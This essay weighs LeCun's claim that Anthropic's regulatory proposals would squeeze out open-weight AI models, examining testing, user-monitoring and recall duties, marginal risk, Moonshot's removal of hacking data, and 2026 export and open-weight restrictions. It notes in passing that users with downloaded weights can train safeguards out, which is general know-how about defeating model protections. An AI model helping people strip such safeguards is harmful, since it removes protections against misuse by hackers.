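For LeCun's prediction about open models to come true, several things have to happen in turn, though nobody has to plan the sequence. First, an AI company publicises the misuse of its model. Alarmed lawmakers then give AI developers new duties, some of which assume that a developer still controls its model after releasing it. A developer that has published its model's weights has lost that control and cannot perform those duties, so it has to stop publishing weights. Its customers then turn to companies that sell closed models, such as Anthropic.

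The news site Forkast made a version of the argument based on cost. It argued that the mandatory safety tests Anthropic supports would be manageable for a company worth about $965 billion but a serious barrier for smaller labs and open-source contributors. Expensive requirements hurt small firms whether or not they publish their weights, while a requirement to control models after release hurts all open-weight developers, even rich ones.

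### Testing a model and monitoring its users

Suppose a law requires developers to test powerful models for hacking ability before release. A closed-model developer can run the tests and fix what it can before opening its service to the public. An open-weight developer can do the same before publishing the weights, because until then it has the only copy.

If the law also required developers to watch for hackers among their users and cut them off, a closed developer could comply, as Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 shows. An open-weight developer could comply only by keeping its weights private, however much money or staff it had. The requirement would therefore effectively ban open-weight models, even if the law never mentioned them.

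Testing could still block some open models, depending on what counts as passing. A closed developer might pass by showing that its safeguards keep a capable model from helping hackers. Anyone with the weights can train such safeguards out, so a careful examiner would judge an open-weight model by what it can do without them. A closed model could then pass while an equally capable open one failed. Such a test would let weaker open models through but might keep the most capable ones off the market.

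### LeCun's allies and the replies to them

When LeCun accused the heads of three AI companies of seeking regulatory capture in October 2023, he was referring mostly to fears of human extinction. According to Tech Newsday, he said it would be a "catastrophe" if a few companies on the American West Coast and in China controlled AI, and with it people's whole "digital diet". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar accusation in the Australian Financial Review that month. He said some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source, and he particularly opposed licences for AI.

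David Sacks was more concerned about startups. Pietsch reported that in October 2025 he held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting them. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, recounts that by August 2026 Sacks was attacking the idea of a federal regulator. He predicted that AI models would queue for approval, as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV, while China's would not. That would delay Claude as well as its open competitors, so his prediction supports the charge of capture less than the claim that regulation would slow AI generally.

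Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, criticised people close to Anthropic and OpenAI for funding groups that campaign for stricter regulation, and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported in September 2026. His criticism is more credible because he is an investor in Anthropic and would profit if it shut out its competitors, although his investment firm also backs other technology companies.

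Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun in 2023, telling CNBC that his company was not seeking regulatory capture and that people should discuss the risks of superintelligent AI before it exists. Anthropic replied in 2025 with Jack Clark's proposal for thresholds and Amodei's October statement.

Amodei returned to the subject in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law the company supported, exempts firms below $500 million in revenue.

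Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for federal law, also sets high thresholds. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised €1 billion in a day, according to Kitson's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). If the thresholds are annual, the company would probably be exempt unless it spent nearly all of that money within a year.

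Exemptions like these largely answer Forkast's objection, but they don't protect startups that build on someone else's open-weight model. If a law stopped a large developer from publishing its models, those startups would lose their supply of models. Harry Godfrey, who represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups, called a ban on open models an "existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

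Kahn thought Sacks had presented a false choice. He wrote that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, even though big chains probably find it easier to comply. This is a fair reply to the argument about cost, but it does not answer LeCun's argument about open models, because food safety rules make restaurants more expensive to run without making any kind of restaurant impossible.

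### Anthropic's record on open weights

In July 2023 Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee about released model weights. A company that controls its model can alter it or revoke a user's access, he said, but after an uncontrolled release "It's entirely out of your hands" (full exchange in Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He called the trend towards larger open models "very dangerous", but said that the ones released so far posed limited risks and that smaller open models had a place. He wanted Congress to challenge advocates of open release to find safeguards that users could not easily remove.

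None of that amounts to a ban. But earlier in the hearing, chairman Richard Blumenthal had asked whether the law should require developers to be able to shut down dangerous systems. Amodei said this made "a lot of sense" and that there should also be a way to recall models when the tests turned out to be wrong. A developer cannot shut down or recall copies that other people have downloaded, so the duty Amodei endorsed, taken literally, would keep open-weight models off the market. Of all his statements to Congress, this endorsement best supports LeCun's suspicion.

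The state laws that Anthropic later supported require less. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published alongside the June 2026 proposal, lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and describes them as requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Open-weight developers can do all of that, although they will hear about fewer incidents than a company that sees every request. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Amodei says Anthropic was "ambivalent" about SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill, and objected to its lower threshold for exemption.

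Anthropic's June 2026 proposal went well beyond transparency. It called for independent evaluators to review the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block a dangerous one. Amodei writes in his essay that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed", and reversal raises the same problem that came up in 2023. The government could order Anthropic to switch Claude off, but ordering an open-weight developer to stop distributing a model would not bring back the copies people had already downloaded. A rule that every release must be reversible would therefore prohibit open-weight releases. Amodei does not propose such a rule, but he also does not explain how an open-weight release could be reversed.

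In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested legislation built on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- independent evaluators working inside AI companies
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- controls on the pace of the most advanced AI

None of these five principles, in headline form, requires a developer to monitor users or recall a model, so a company could in principle follow them all and still publish its weights. The controls on pace would restrain the leading companies most. In August, Amodei had said that his preferred version would not restrict companies that were catching up, which would help open-weight developers. But if everyone had to slow down together, the leaders would keep their lead, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning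 the race.

The November essay's proposals would still allow restrictions in two other ways. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a state could use that freedom to require monitoring. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly quotes passages in which he also says AI companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A court might decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless. At the 2023 hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared doing so to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets.

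Amodei answered LeCun most directly in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that forbidding American businesses to use open models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. His denial fits his testimony, the laws Anthropic backed and its later proposals, if "ban" means a ban on all open-weights models.

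In the same statement, Amodei supports three measures that could still hurt open-weight developers: chip controls, mandatory testing, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He acknowledges that many of the companies doing this release open-weight models. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, regards distillation as a form of learning rather than theft. In the full headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he writes that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good."

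That is an exaggeration, but Anthropic has been less friendly to open weights than its rivals. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign an open letter, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed only after their absence drew attention. Both also sell closed models, so commercial interest alone does not explain why Anthropic did not sign.

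### How much danger open weights add

Amodei said he did not sign the letter because it asserted that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

The disagreement is about marginal risk. If hackers can already get the same help from ordinary tools or other models, publishing one more model does little harm, and defenders can use it to find flaws in their own software. AISLE found that small open models could recognise some of the flaws Mythos had found, which supports this view. Yoshua Bengio argued the other side at the 2023 hearing, saying that as open models improve, bad actors don't need much expertise or huge amounts of computing power to take advantage of them.

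Amodei's strongest example is biology, where he fears AI could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. The balance in cybersecurity is less clear, because defenders can sometimes fix a flaw soon after a model finds it. But a developer cannot reverse a mistaken release of weights the way it can correct a mistake with a closed model.

The answer also changes with each release. Once a capable model is available to download, releasing a similar one adds little danger. A regulator who looked only at marginal risk could therefore approve a series of slightly more capable models that together made attacks much easier. For the same reason, stopping an American company from publishing a model achieves little if an equally capable Chinese one is already available.

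The Chinese company Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose weights became public in November. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the model's failure rate on that test, but took away about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

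Moonshot's method suits open weights because the developer applies it before release and does not have to monitor users afterwards. Users cannot restore missing knowledge as easily as they can remove a refusal, although someone with the right data could do it through further training. Moonshot showed that an open-weight developer can reduce a model's hacking ability, but it still published a model far more capable than its last.

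Both sides can also cite the GTG-1002 campaign. The hackers used Anthropic's closed model, so a law against open models would not have stopped them. But Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts, while Moonshot could not detect or ban someone running a downloaded copy of its Kimi model.

### Restrictions in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's own models, barring foreign nationals from using the newest ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring this about with its warnings. The article cites a Financial Times count of words in official statements, posts and articles. Five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times the rate for OpenAI and its chief executive.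 The count does not show why officials imposed the restriction.

LeCun opposed the restriction. Speaking in Paris, he compared it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was defending foreigners' access to products made by the company he had accused of trying to eliminate open models. The episode supported his general case for openness. The government could cut off foreign users because Anthropic controls who uses its models, but it could not have cut off people abroad who had already downloaded a model's weights. However, if Anthropic's warnings contributed to the restriction, they hurt its own sales first. Kahn reported that the restriction was temporary.

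The following month, the Trump administration considered action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot had already released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had contributed to the complaints about distillation by telling a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had copied from its models on a record scale. LeCun had predicted that fear of cyberattacks would threaten open models, but the immediate cause here was a strong Chinese competitor, and the accusation concerned copying.

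In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed limits on Chinese open-weight models. In their report, they called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They objected to where the models came from and recommended building up American open models to increase competition. In the short term their limits would still help closed American companies, because Chinese labs make many of the best open models.

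LeCun's prediction about legislation has hardly been tested yet. The AI Kill Switch Act would create the kind of duty he feared, but misuse by hackers did not prompt it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

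### Interests on both sides

Anthropic sells a closed model and has never released an open-weight one, so it would probably gain if open models became scarcer. That is a good reason to check its evidence, but it does not show that the evidence is false. It also does not show that the British government's tests of Mythos, whose results suit Anthropic, are inaccurate.

LeCun also had commercial interests, first at Meta and then at AMI Labs, which Kitson describes as open source. If such interests were enough to discredit an argument, his would fail along with Amodei's. People's investments also don't reliably predict their opinions. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, defended the company against Sacks as "one of the good guys", according to Nolan. Lonsdale, who has also invested in Anthropic, called the policies it was pushing "very dangerous".

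LeCun has not settled on one account of Amodei's motives. In October 2026 he told Fortune that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In a November post, however, he wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and so that he would stay in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He dated this back to the language model GPT-2, when Amodei worked at OpenAI and the company at first released only part of the model because it feared misuse.

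The two accounts are compatible if Amodei sincerely fears AI, exaggerates to persuade others, and believes he is the right person to control it. But that charge is more about power than profit. LeCun supported it by claiming that Amodei left OpenAI because "he wasn't going to have control", but he offered no evidence that outsiders could check. LeCun was replying to a clip of the 2023 testimony, in which Amodei warned that nobody can take back released weights, which is true whatever his motives were.
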